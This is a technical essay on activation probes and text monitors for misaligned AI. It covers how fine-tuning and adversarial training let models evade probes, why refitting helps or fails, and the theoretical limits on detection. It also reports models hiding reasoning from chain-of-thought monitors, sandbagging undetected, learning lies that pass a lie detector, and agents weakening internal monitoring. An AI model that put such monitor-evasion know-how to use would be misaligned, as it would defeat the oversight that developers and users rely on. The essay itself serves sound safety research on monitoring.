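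A model update can sometimes move the signal to a direction the probe doesn't read. No threshold on the old score will then recover it, but retraining the probe might. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how updates affect four kinds of probe on two open-weight models. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more for only 1.9% of probes after quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, but for 43% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model.

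The damage was often worse at a low FPR. For probes that detect high-stakes conversations, the median loss across all updates was 0.014 in AUROC and 11.7 points in recall at a 1% FPR. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the models usually still contained the information but represented it differently. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by learning a map between the old and new models' activations on the same texts, which worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

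Duan judged those repairs by AUROC, which ignores the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two similar maps in 27 tests each. The FPR at the old threshold was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests of the first map and in 13 tests of the second. An operator who repairs the weights therefore has to set the threshold again.

Training can also remove the information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model so that its activations match a reconstruction built from what a probe could recover. Newly trained probes also lost accuracy, because the training had removed the content that the first probe couldn't read. Refitting a probe can't recover that content.

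### Published falls in recall and AUROC

Four studies measured how much optimisation lowered a detector's performance. In some tests by Bailey and colleagues, recall at a 1% FPR fell from 100% to 0%. McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Chameleons*, found that recall at a 1% FPR fell substantially even for probes trained afterwards on the changed model. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, found that probes that had caught every case fell to a recall of 4% and an AUROC of 0.61. After refitting, recall was about 15%. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, the AUROC of the text-based audit fell from 0.978 to 0.560.

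We can't tell from a recall of 0% alone which fault caused it, so interpreting the first result depends on the argument about what the attacker can alter. Where the attacker changed only a request, the probe had lost its separation. The second result is harder to dismiss as the effect of an outdated probe, because McGuinness and colleagues trained the new probes and set their thresholds on the model after the change.

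The third result includes both recall and AUROC, so we can check one against the other. If the two bell curves have equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.61 means their centers are only 0.39 standard deviations apart. The threshold for a 1% FPR is 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean, and about 3% of the bad cases score above it. That is close to the 4% recall Keenan and colleagues measured (95% interval 0.5% to 10%). They kept the same benign scores and threshold throughout, so recall fell because the probe's score had lost nearly all its power to separate these cases from benign ones, not because the threshold shifted.

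The text audit fits a new classifier to the answers of each model it examines, so old weights or an old threshold can't explain why its AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.560. The features it measures, such as answer length and the number of hedging phrases, had almost stopped differing. The 95% interval for the final AUROC is 0.53 to 0.60. Ten more models trained the same way gave values between 0.45 and 0.58, although one of them turned out not to be sandbagging. In the two-bell-curve model, the fall in AUROC would reduce recall at a 1% FPR from 70% to 2%.

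### What an average over concepts hides

Keenan and colleagues averaged their results over ten concepts that a probe might look for, including deception, sycophancy, physics and urgent or panicked writing, and repeated the training three times. In one run, the average recall was 3.8% but the median was 1%. Recall was 24% for urgent writing, 8% for physics and at most 2% for each of the other eight concepts, so urgent writing accounted for nearly two thirds of the average.

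For detecting deception, the relevant figure is the recall for deception, which was at most 2% in each of the three runs. The average hides both weak and strong results. In the two-bell-curve model, a recall of 24% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.87, and 2% to about 0.58, so a single AUROC of 0.61 describes neither probe well.

Averaging also weakens the check against the model. If half of the probes had an AUROC of 1.00 and the other half 0.22, the average would still be 0.61, but average recall at a 1% FPR would be about 50% instead of the predicted 3%. The observed recall of 4% makes such an extreme split unlikely, but it doesn't show that the ten probes behaved alike.

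### Why these are stress tests

None of the four studies measured a detector in deployment. Researchers deliberately produced the evasion, usually in small open-weight models, because such tests require access to weights and activations. McGuinness and colleagues used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the sandbagging study adapted its attack on a 3-billion-parameter model. Keenan and colleagues worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter model, but they also got a recall of 12% on a 70-billion-parameter model, so the effect isn't confined to the smallest models.

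The tests also leave out some of what a real adversary would face. Keenan and colleagues used short synthetic passages, and their model never had to carry out a bad act while evading the probe. A deployed agent would have to do both, which may be harder, although it could also change what it says or does. McGuinness and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. A recall of 4% is evidence that a model can be made to evade a probe to that degree, but it is a poor estimate of the recall an operator will see this year, especially because unmodified models mostly failed to evade the probes.

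As upper bounds on worst-case recall the results are stronger, but each holds only for its own kind of adversary and probe.

### What refitting recovers

A refitted detector can fail either because the activations no longer contain the information or because the new training data don't show where it is now encoded. Keenan and colleagues refitted their probes in two ways, which helps to distinguish these causes.

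| Probe | Training cases | Recall on evasive cases at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary cases, read by the original model | 4% |
| Refitted | Ordinary cases, read by the changed model | 15% |
| Refitted with labels | Evasive cases already identified as such | 99% |

The first refit caught only 15% of evasive cases, with a margin of error of 13 points, so the improvement from 4% is uncertain. An operator who tested it only on ordinary cases would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked, because its accuracy there was 0.996, compared with 0.998 for the original probes.

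The second refit had 99% recall and an AUROC of 0.999. The activations still contained a signal that the evasive cases were bad, but no longer where the original probe or the first refit measured it. Keenan and colleagues point out that a defender who could confidently label these cases wouldn't need the monitor. That is a little too pessimistic, because an investigation might uncover a few dozen evasive cases and a probe trained on them might find the rest. But the second refit was tested on cases from the same model that supplied its training examples, and the adversary hadn't yet responded to the new probe.

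Developers could also refit a probe repeatedly while the model is changing. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) did this with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty, training the model to lower its probe scores in the hope of improving its behaviour. When the probes stayed fixed, the model soon reached low scores but kept giving harmful answers. When the team updated the probes after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer. On MASK, the honesty score of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several.

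New linear probes trained on the finished models worked about as well as probes on the original models. AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. This is good evidence that training against a probe need not erase what the probe measures, but weaker evidence about detection at a low FPR. In the two-bell-curve model, AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 correspond to a recall of only about 20% to 30% at a 1% FPR, so the harmfulness probes may have missed most cases at that rate both before and after. The team also took its main test cases from the same dataset as the training cases, and nobody had optimised those cases against the new probes.

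The improvement in behaviour is also limited, because many of the harmless answers were disrupted text, especially from one of the two models trained for harmlessness. Explicit refusals stayed at 1% or less. Answers on MASK remained coherent, but Smith and colleagues have questioned whether that benchmark's labels capture lying.

### A limit on any detector

If optimisation makes bad cases look enough like benign ones, no refitted detector can recover the lost separation, because the overlap between the two limits how well any detector can tell them apart.

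The total variation distance v measures how much the activations a detector might read differ between bad and benign cases. Any set A of activations contains some fraction of the bad cases and some fraction of the benign ones, and v is the largest difference between these fractions over all choices of A. It is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a study of software meant to detect AI-written essays, gives this definition.

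A detector with a threshold flags exactly the activations in one such set. Recall is the share of bad cases in the set, and the FPR is the share of benign cases in it. Their difference can't exceed the largest possible difference, so

recall ≤ FPR + v.

Recall also can't exceed 100%. The ROC curve must therefore stay below a line that starts at a height of v on the left edge, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 100% at an FPR of 1 − v, and then runs flat. The area under the sloping part is (1 − v)(1 + v)/2, and the area under the flat part is v. Added together, they give

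AUROC ≤ 1/2 + v − v²/2.

| Distance v | Highest recall at 1% FPR | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.595 |
| 0.3 | 31% | 0.755 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 0.995 |

When v is 0.1, neither a larger probe nor more training data can raise recall above 11% at a 1% FPR. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives the AUROC limit for detectors of AI-written text and constructs an example that reaches it exactly, so v alone can't give a tighter limit.

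Most detectors will fall short of the limit at a low FPR. In the two-bell-curve model, when only the bad scores drop and the bells are one standard deviation apart, the distance between the two sets of scores is 0.38. That distance limits recall to 39% at a 1% FPR and AUROC to 0.81, but the actual figures are 9% and 0.76. Recall exceeds the FPR by the full 38 points at a threshold of 0.5, where recall is 69% and the FPR is 31%, which is too high for most operators to use.

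An adaptive adversary can also lower v, so worst-case recall is at most the FPR plus the smallest v that any adversary in the class can reach while keeping the bad behaviour. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* notes that the original argument assumes a single, known distribution for each group. That assumption fails for an operator with many kinds of users and adversaries.

### What a poor AUROC says about the limit

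Researchers rarely know v for activations, which may contain thousands of numbers per token. A detector's results give only a lower bound on v. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) explains that a high AUROC proves that two groups differ, but an AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove that they are alike, because another detector might separate them.

The refitted probes show how large this uncertainty can be. The original probes' AUROC of 0.61 implies only that v is at least 0.12. The probes trained on labelled evasive cases caught 98.6% at a 1% FPR, which implies that v between the evasive and comparison cases in that test is at least 0.976. From the original AUROC alone, a reader might have concluded that the signal was almost gone.

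AUROC can also fall below 0.5 while the groups remain easy to separate. On a 27-billion-parameter model, Keenan and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.02 and a recall of 0%. The evasive cases scored below the benign ones in 98% of comparisons, so flagging unusually low scores would have separated the groups very well. Part of the difference may come from the test, because the evasive cases appeared at the end of long conversations and the benign ones stood alone. An adversary who expected the operator to flag low scores would have reason to aim for the middle of the benign range.

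The limit also depends on how much evidence each decision uses. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that v grows when a detector sees many independent samples from the same source. Suppose activations fall in a particular set in 45% of a benign model's transcripts and 55% of a bad model's. A single transcript is weak evidence, but with 400 from each model, the expected counts are 180 and 220. These are about four standard deviations apart, and recall at a 1% FPR is back to roughly 95%.

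This helps an auditor who judges whole models more than a monitor that must judge a single request. It also assumes that the bad model differs a little in every transcript. If only one transcript in a hundred differs, the average difference shrinks from 10 points to 0.1, and the auditor needs about 4 million transcripts for the same result.

### Visible harm leaves a signal

An adversary can't reduce v to zero if the outputs have to remain visibly bad. The model computes its outputs from its activations, so if two groups of outputs differ, the activations that produced them must differ too.

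To see why, let B be any set of outputs, such as those a careful reader would call harmful, and let φ(x) be the chance that activations x lead to an output in B. The average of φ over bad cases is the share of bad cases with outputs in B, and likewise for benign cases. We can also treat φ as a detector that flags activations x with probability φ(x). The limit on recall minus FPR covers detectors that flag at random, so the difference between the two shares can't exceed the v of the activations. This is a form of the data-processing inequality, which holds that processing data can't make two groups easier to tell apart. *The Quality of the Covariance Selection Through Detection Problem and AUC Bounds* (2016) states the inequality for detectors' scores, with another measure of difference.

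Suppose a reader judges 90% of outputs from bad cases harmful, and 1% of outputs from benign cases. Then v is at least 0.89 for the activations, and some detector that reads activations must have at least 90% recall at a 1% FPR, because it could finish the model's computation and judge the output as the reader would. When Bailey and colleagues reduced recall to 0%, the model still gave harmful answers in most attempts, so the signal was in its activations even though the probe's score didn't show it.

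The guarantee covers all the activations that determine the output. A probe may read only some of these, and its score can discard part of the signal they carry. The inequality implies only that some detector exists. That detector may be nonlinear or require a lot of compute, and the available labels may not be enough to find it.

The inequality guarantees nothing when the text looks innocent, which is when people most want help from activations. If the outputs of bad and benign cases have the same distribution, the lower bound it gives on v is zero. If the output is visibly harmful, a text monitor can catch it too, and the probe's main advantage is that it takes less compute.

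When the AUROC of the text audit for sandbagging fell to 0.560, the model still answered 42.5% of questions correctly without its trigger and 2.5% with it. Marking the answers would reveal this 40-point difference, so v between the two conditions is at least 0.4. But marking can't show why an answer is wrong. A deliberate mistake can match an honest one word for word, and a weak model may make as many mistakes. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, the text audit gave four models that weren't sandbagging the same verdict as the adapted sandbagging model.

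A model's intent to deceive may still be detectable, as it was in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test of models that denied having a hidden goal. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that some probes react when a model has instructions to deceive, even if its answer happens to be correct. Those probes might be useful for monitoring intent, but they couldn't distinguish successful deception from failed deception. They may also have been reacting to the instructions in the prompt, and a model with its own reasons to deceive wouldn't need such instructions.

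*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that such probes rely on a deceptive model representing a gap between its real goals and its stated ones. A model that sincerely believes its harmful conduct is right would have no such gap. A plan can also be absent from the activations until a trigger appears, because the model's weights can store the response to it. Once the model acts on the plan and its outputs become visibly harmful, the inequality again guarantees a signal, but by then it is too late for the early warning the probe was meant to give.

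## Does anything in practice optimise against the detector?

Researchers have lowered a probe's recall from 100% to 4% by training a model to evade it. Operators should expect a similar drop only if something outside the laboratory lowers detector scores without removing the bad behaviour. This could be an external attacker who keeps trying until something gets through, training that happens to reward low scores, a developer who discards flagged models, or a model that learns from what the detector flags. Together, these determine q, the share of bad cases that have adapted. The first two views differ mainly on how large q is.

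### Outside attackers

People do attack commercial models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, describes internal and external testers searching for jailbreaks, then retesting to check that the ones they found no longer work. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But these tests concern the whole model, and someone who writes a jailbreak usually wants to get past the model's refusals and may not know about probes.

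Such an attacker can still end up adapting to a probe. If a service blocks whatever its probe flags, a jailbreak works only if it gets past both the model's refusals and the probe. People share the jailbreaks that work, so over time the ones in circulation are those the probe misses. This could already be happening to the probes Google runs on Gemini, if they block requests.

Because q is a fraction of cases rather than of attackers, it can also change quickly. Suppose a service receives 9,000 bad requests a day from people who never adapt. If someone posts a prompt that evades the probe and others use it for another 1,000 bad requests a day, q rises from 0 to 10%. It drops again when the operator finds the prompt and retrains the probe, and rises when someone posts another. A value of q measured in a month when no such prompt was in use would be a poor guide to the next month.

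### When training rewards low scores

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies what happens when a developer uses a lie detector to help label training data. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 pairs of answers, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicts facts in the prompt. They trained a probe on 5% of the data and used it to check the rest for lies. A simulated labeller then usually preferred the lie if the probe had missed it and the truth if the probe had caught it. A missed lie scores 2, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1, so lying without being caught always scores highest.

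They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these preferences in two ways. In one, the model wrote its own answers and learned from their scores. In the other, it learned only from the fixed pairs.

| How the model learned | Detector's recall during training | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| From its own attempts | 95% | 8% |
| From its own attempts | 57% | 93% |
| From fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

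Models that learned from their own attempts were mostly honest when the detector's recall was above around 70% to 75%. Below that, more than 85% of their answers were lies, and nearly all of those lies scored under the detector's threshold.

A lie earned 2 points if the detector missed it and lost 1 if it was caught, while the truth earned 1. At recall r, a lie was worth 2 − 3r points on average, which exceeds 1 only if r is below a third. A model that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should therefore have stayed honest whenever recall was above about 33%. These models began lying at twice that recall, presumably because they had learned which lies would pass. Models that learned from fixed pairs had less chance to find this out, and their rate of lying rose only gradually as recall fell.

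With the same detector, the choice of threshold can determine whether training produces honesty or evasion. The detector's recall in this experiment was about 91% at a 1% FPR and about 68% at 0.1%, so a developer who chose the stricter threshold to give reviewers fewer false alarms could get evasion instead of honesty. The corrected deception probe that Cooney and colleagues tested had a recall of 73% at a 1% FPR, which is around the point where the outcome switches. Cundy and Gleave expect the exact switching point to depend on the data, though, and they used only one dataset.

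Increasing the penalty for departing from the starting model also helped, and with a detector recall of about 70% it brought the share of lies towards zero. The authors doubt that this is practical for the largest models, whose developers now tend to use weak penalties. They also expect larger models to learn from fewer missed lies, which would raise the recall needed for honesty, although detectors also tend to improve with model size.

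The language model that judged the answers agreed with people 91% of the time, so some of the 8% in the first row may be judging errors. The detector always read the original model's activations, not the trained model's, so the trained model could lower its score only by changing its wording. Many of the evasive answers still scored well above truthful ones, and a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

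Training with a detector in the loop doesn't always produce evasion. High static recall prevented it here, but many published probes don't reach that recall at a low false positive rate.

### Pressure on a different monitor

Developers can also create this pressure by accident. Many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer, and text monitors check it for signs of misconduct. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, and automated graders help set those rewards. If the graders can see the chain of thought, the model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of it.

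OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally trained models against their chain of thought (CoT), which some detectors read, by letting the reward process see it. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that a grader with this access scored 1.5% of the attempts in training GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, the reward process had access to the CoT in 8% of training episodes for three models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that this error went unnoticed for a long time and that Anthropic had made similar mistakes before.

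OpenAI found no large effect on how easily monitors could read the reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, mostly agreed but pointed out that small effects could still matter. If a model mentions a hidden goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those, then only 15 attempts in a million create any pressure, too few for OpenAI's measurements to pick up. But leading companies train on so many attempts that even this fraction might include more marked-down attempts than most experiments on the subject have used.

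OpenAI found the problem using a system it had built to detect automatically when graders can see the chain of thought. It has since written in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The *Safety overview* describes keeping the chain of thought useful for monitoring as a core goal of OpenAI's research.

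Anyone relying on probes needs to know whether pressure on a text monitor also lowers probe scores. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, presented at ICML 2026, found that linear probes on activations kept high recall even after models had learned to fool a monitor of their written reasoning. This supports using a probe as a second detector and keeping it out of training, but the probe could still be affected in other settings. Redwood Research notes that training only on a model's final outputs can change its written reasoning, so pressure on one part of a model's behaviour sometimes spreads to another.

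### Discarding flagged models

Developers can select for low detector scores without training on them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks how often its monitors flag a model during reinforcement learning and uses these flags to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before advancing to the next stage, and that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

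Screening of this kind is useful. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, 20 of them misaligned, and a detector with 95% recall and a 1% FPR. The detector flags 19 of the misaligned models and about one of the others. That leaves 80 models, one of them misaligned, so the misaligned share has fallen from 20% to just over 1%. But the detector can't help find the last misaligned model, because its recall on those that remain is zero, even though no model has changed in response to it.

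A single round of selection optimises only weakly against the detector, because the developer can choose only among the models that exist. Repeated rounds are more worrying, because a developer who changes a run after each flag, resumes it and keeps whatever scores well is gradually doing what training on the score would do, with the developer's decisions in place of the reward.

At OpenAI, training probably optimises against text monitors more than against probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the company first screens much of its agents' activity with activation probes, but sends frontier reinforcement learning runs directly to an AI reviewer that reads the agent's reasoning and actions.

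### Models that see the verdicts

An agent may learn during its own session what a monitor flags, for example when the monitor blocks an action. Keenan and colleagues found that when unmodified models were told to lower their probe scores, AUROC and recall at a 1% FPR stayed mostly unchanged. This is the most direct evidence for a small q, because researchers had not trained the models to evade detection. However, the models were open-weight, and more capable models may be better at lowering their scores.

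A result like this can go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's experience with text monitors shows. Before Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warned that safety tests could become too optimistic if models learned to reshape that reasoning. In September 2026 the *Safety overview* reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought (one measure rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, according to the news site Forkast) and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. By November, thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* was quoting OpenAI's finding that the next Astra model was even better at evasion in some tests.

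These findings are about monitors that read text, and a model that can control its words may have much less control over its activations. The findings are also mostly about the ability to evade. OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. A model that can evade but rarely misbehaves might produce few adaptive cases.

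Some of the decline, however, appeared without any such instruction. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a distinction from Astra's system card (OpenAI's safety report on the model) between tests that give the model an incentive to evade and tests that don't. This is close to the distinction between adaptive and static curves. OpenAI's standard tests also showed a decrease in incriminating information in the model's reasoning. A static curve measured on one model may therefore be too high for its successor, even if the successor isn't trying to evade anything.

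This also makes it harder to tell whether behaviour has improved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often. But if false alarms are rare, the number of flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor's recall fell from 80% to 40%. We can't tell which explanation is right from the flag count alone, though the first may well be, because OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better and actions are harder to disguise than thoughts.

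The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that the agents did this during ordinary coding work, and that OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet and is testing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored. A good ROC curve does not help if an agent switches the detector off.

### How both views can be right

This evidence suggests that few models currently evade probes on their own initiative, that outside attackers could produce a substantial share of adaptive cases, and that training could do so by mistake. It doesn't give a value for q, but we can still work out how much q matters.

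Overall recall is again the average of static and adaptive recall, weighted by q. The table uses 95% for static recall and 4% for adaptive recall, the figure Keenan and colleagues got from a model trained to evade detection.

| Share of bad cases that are adaptive (q) | Overall recall | Share of missed cases that are adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 1% | 94% | 16% |
| 5% | 90% | 50% |
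| 10% | 86% | 68% |
| 50% | about 50% | 95% |

When q is 10%, the static figure is 9 points too high and the adaptive figure is 82 points too low, so the first view is much better for forecasting how many bad cases the detector will catch. But the detector misses 141 of every 1,000 bad cases, and 96 of those are adaptive, so anyone investigating the misses would be dealing mostly with the cases that the second view is about.

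The same sums can help decide where to direct effort. At a q of 10%, raising static recall from 95% to 99% adds 3.6 points to overall recall, the same as raising adaptive recall from 4% to 40%. Which is easier depends on the detector. This comparison counts every case equally. If each adaptive case does five times as much harm as an ordinary one, a detector with 95% static recall and 4% adaptive recall catches 86% of the cases but prevents only about 63% of the harm.

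### Removing only what the detector catches

Even if adaptive cases are rare among new arrivals, they can build up. Suppose 100 new accounts start misusing a service each month, 10 of them adaptive. Each month the detector catches 95% of the ordinary bad accounts and 4% of the adaptive ones, and the operator closes them. The rest carry on, with the same chance of detection the next month.

| | First month | Twelfth month | Eventually |
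|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bad accounts | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Adaptive accounts | 10 | 97 | 250 |
| q | 10% | 51% | 73% |
| Accounts caught in the month | 86 | 94 | 100 |
| Recall | 86% | 49% | 29% |

An ordinary bad account rarely lasts beyond its first month, while an adaptive one lasts 25 months on average. Adaptive accounts therefore accumulate, and recall falls from 86% to 29% even though the detector is the same and no attacker has become more skilful. The operator also closes more accounts each month than before, which could easily look like progress. The closed accounts wouldn't reveal the problem either, because adaptive accounts make up fewer than one in 200 of those caught in the first month and only one in ten at the end. Retraining and testing the detector on past catches would still mainly cover ordinary cases.

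The build-up is smaller if adaptive accounts also leave for reasons other than detection. If a fifth of the accounts that escape detection leave each month, q settles at about 31% and recall at 66%. The build-up would be larger if those who escape taught others how.

Selection against the detector could also happen between generations of models. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, and that the new models may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. If a detector has already filtered those outputs, any misconduct left in them is the kind it misses.

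To estimate q, an operator has to look at cases that the detector didn't flag. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its probes to the AI reviewer. According to the technology news site Diario TI, the company does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. In the example above, the detector misses 245 bad accounts a month in the long run, nearly all of them adaptive, and a 5% sample of unflagged accounts would contain about 12 of them. In the first month, when the detector misses only 14, the sample would have about an even chance of containing none.

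The sample also helps only if the reviewer recognises the misaligned cases in it. OpenAI's reviewer relies partly on the agent's chain of thought, which Astra can control better than earlier models could. The estimate would miss cases that evade both the probe and the reviewer, so q could be higher than estimated.

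## Setting a threshold and reporting results when the adversary may adapt

Suppose an operator runs a detector at a 1% false positive rate over 100,000 transcripts a day, 10 of which are bad. Its recall is 95% on ordinary bad transcripts and 4% on bad transcripts from an adversary that has adapted.

| Per day | Ordinary bad cases | Adapted bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts flagged | 9.5 | 0.4 |
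| Benign transcripts flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All alarms | 1,009 | 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 106 | 1 in 2,500 |

The detector has almost stopped working, but the daily number of alarms has fallen by only 9. The daily count of false alarms varies by about 31 by chance, so even an operator who knew the old average exactly would need about seven weeks of counts to detect a drop of 9. Reviewers who read every alarm would notice that real ones had become rare, but that would also happen if fewer people were misbehaving.

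*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through similar arithmetic for computer intrusions. In its hypothetical example, a site produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. With perfect recall and an FPR of one in 100,000, two thirds of alarms are real. If recall drops to 70%, the share is still 58%. At an FPR of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson expected security staff to learn quickly to ignore such alarms.

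At a much lower FPR of one in 100,000, the operator in the table would get about one false alarm a day, so the loss of the real alarms would be obvious. But in the two-bell-curve model, that threshold reduces static recall from 95% to about 40%.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

An FPR of 1% is only a convention. The best threshold depends on how rare bad cases are and on what each kind of error costs, and Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show how to find it on an ROC curve. Let p be the share of cases that are bad, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per case is

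cost = p · (1 − recall) · M + (1 − p) · FPR · F.

As the threshold falls, each extra point of FPR costs (1 − p)·F, and each extra point of recall saves p·M. The operator should keep lowering the threshold until the two balance, which happens where

slope of the ROC curve = (1 − p)·F / (p·M).

In Provost and Fawcett's example, benign cases outnumber bad ones by five to one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the best point on the ROC curve is where the slope is 5. If a miss is 25 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best point is where the slope is 1/5, which is further to the right and gives more false alarms and fewer misses.

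For the operator with 10 bad transcripts in 100,000, benign cases outnumber bad ones by about 10,000 to one. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold is where the ROC curve has a slope of 10. The next table gives the best threshold for three weights on a miss, assuming that benign and bad scores follow bell curves of equal spread. Static bad cases centre on 4, as before. Adaptive ones centre on 0.58, which gives 4% recall at a 1% FPR, and we can treat the resulting ROC curve as the worst case for some class of adversary.

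| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Slope | All bad cases static | One in ten adaptive | All adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | FPR 0.5%, recall 92% | FPR 0.5%, recall 83% | Flag almost nothing |
| 10,000 | 1 | FPR 2.3%, recall 98% | FPR 2.6%, recall 89% | FPR 39%, recall 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | FPR 7.7%, recall 99.5% | FPR 39%, recall 96% | Flag almost everything |

The adaptive curve lies close to the diagonal, and its slope is near 1 over most of its length, so each extra point of FPR adds about one point of recall. If the operator needs a slope of at least 10 to justify more alarms, hardly any alarm is worth raising, and the best point is the lower left corner of the plot, where the operator ignores the detector. If a slope of 0.1 is enough, nearly every extra review is worthwhile, and the operator does best at the upper right corner, by reviewing everything. In both cases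 the detector makes no difference to the decision. It still has some value when a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, since the best threshold reduces the daily loss to the equivalent of about 77,000 false alarms, compared with 100,000 at either corner.

Most operators probably face something closer to the middle column. When a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, a few adaptive cases barely move the threshold, because catching them would do more harm through false alarms than it would prevent. When a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, the same few cases raise the best FPR from 7.7% to 39%. An operator worried about rare disasters therefore needs the adaptive curve even if adaptive cases are uncommon.

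Using the static curve isn't reckless when misses do less harm. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, an operator who sets the 0.5% threshold and then meets only adaptive cases gets 500 false alarms a day and prevents harm equivalent to about 230. That net loss is small, and using the detector is better than not using it unless more than 97% of bad cases are adaptive.

An operator can also do better than the worst-case curve by choosing randomly between two thresholds for each case. In the earlier example, attacker X holds recall to 20% at a 1% FPR and 90% at a 5% FPR, while attacker Y holds it to 50% and 55%. If the operator picks each threshold half the time, the FPR is 3%, and recall is 55% against X and 52.5% against Y. The worst-case recalls at the two thresholds, 20% and 55%, average only 37.5%. Recall improves because the adversary must choose an attack before knowing which threshold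 applies, and the gain shrinks if the adversary can retry until the 1% FPR threshold comes up.

Some researchers avoid stating costs by choosing the threshold that maximises recall minus FPR, known as Youden's index. According to *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, the index implies a cost ratio that changes with the base rate. It selects the point where the ROC curve's slope is 1. With 10 bad cases in 100,000, this treats a miss as about 10,000 times as costly as a false alarm, and with one in 100 it treats a miss as 99 times as costly, though few people who use the index would choose both ratios on purpose.

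The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the alarm triggers. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe for catching AI agents that give in to pressure to leak information. With a threshold set for a 5% flag rate per model call, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. That might be acceptable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but not if each flag shuts the agent down. A stricter threshold, set per episode, flagged 0.1% of calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak, but caught only 26% of leaking episodes by the first leak. It had to be set on held-out episodes, because a threshold set on the probe's training episodes didn't carry over.

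### How much a sample can establish

If a detector catches all of 300 bad cases, its true miss rate is probably below about 1%, because a detector that missed 1% would have only a 5% chance of catching them all. If it flags 3 of 300 benign cases, the 95% interval for the true FPR is 0.2% to 2.9%. For the operator above, that means 200 to 2,900 false alarms a day.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing intervals from the normal approximation, which works well for large evaluations. For 3 flags in 300, the approximation gives an interval from slightly below zero to 2.1%, and for no misses in 300, it gives an interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and found that Bayesian intervals and Wilson intervals (a standard correction for proportions) remained reliable at small sizes, while the other methods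 did not. Detector tests need one of these, or an exact binomial interval like the one above, because the rates that matter are very close to 0% or 100%.

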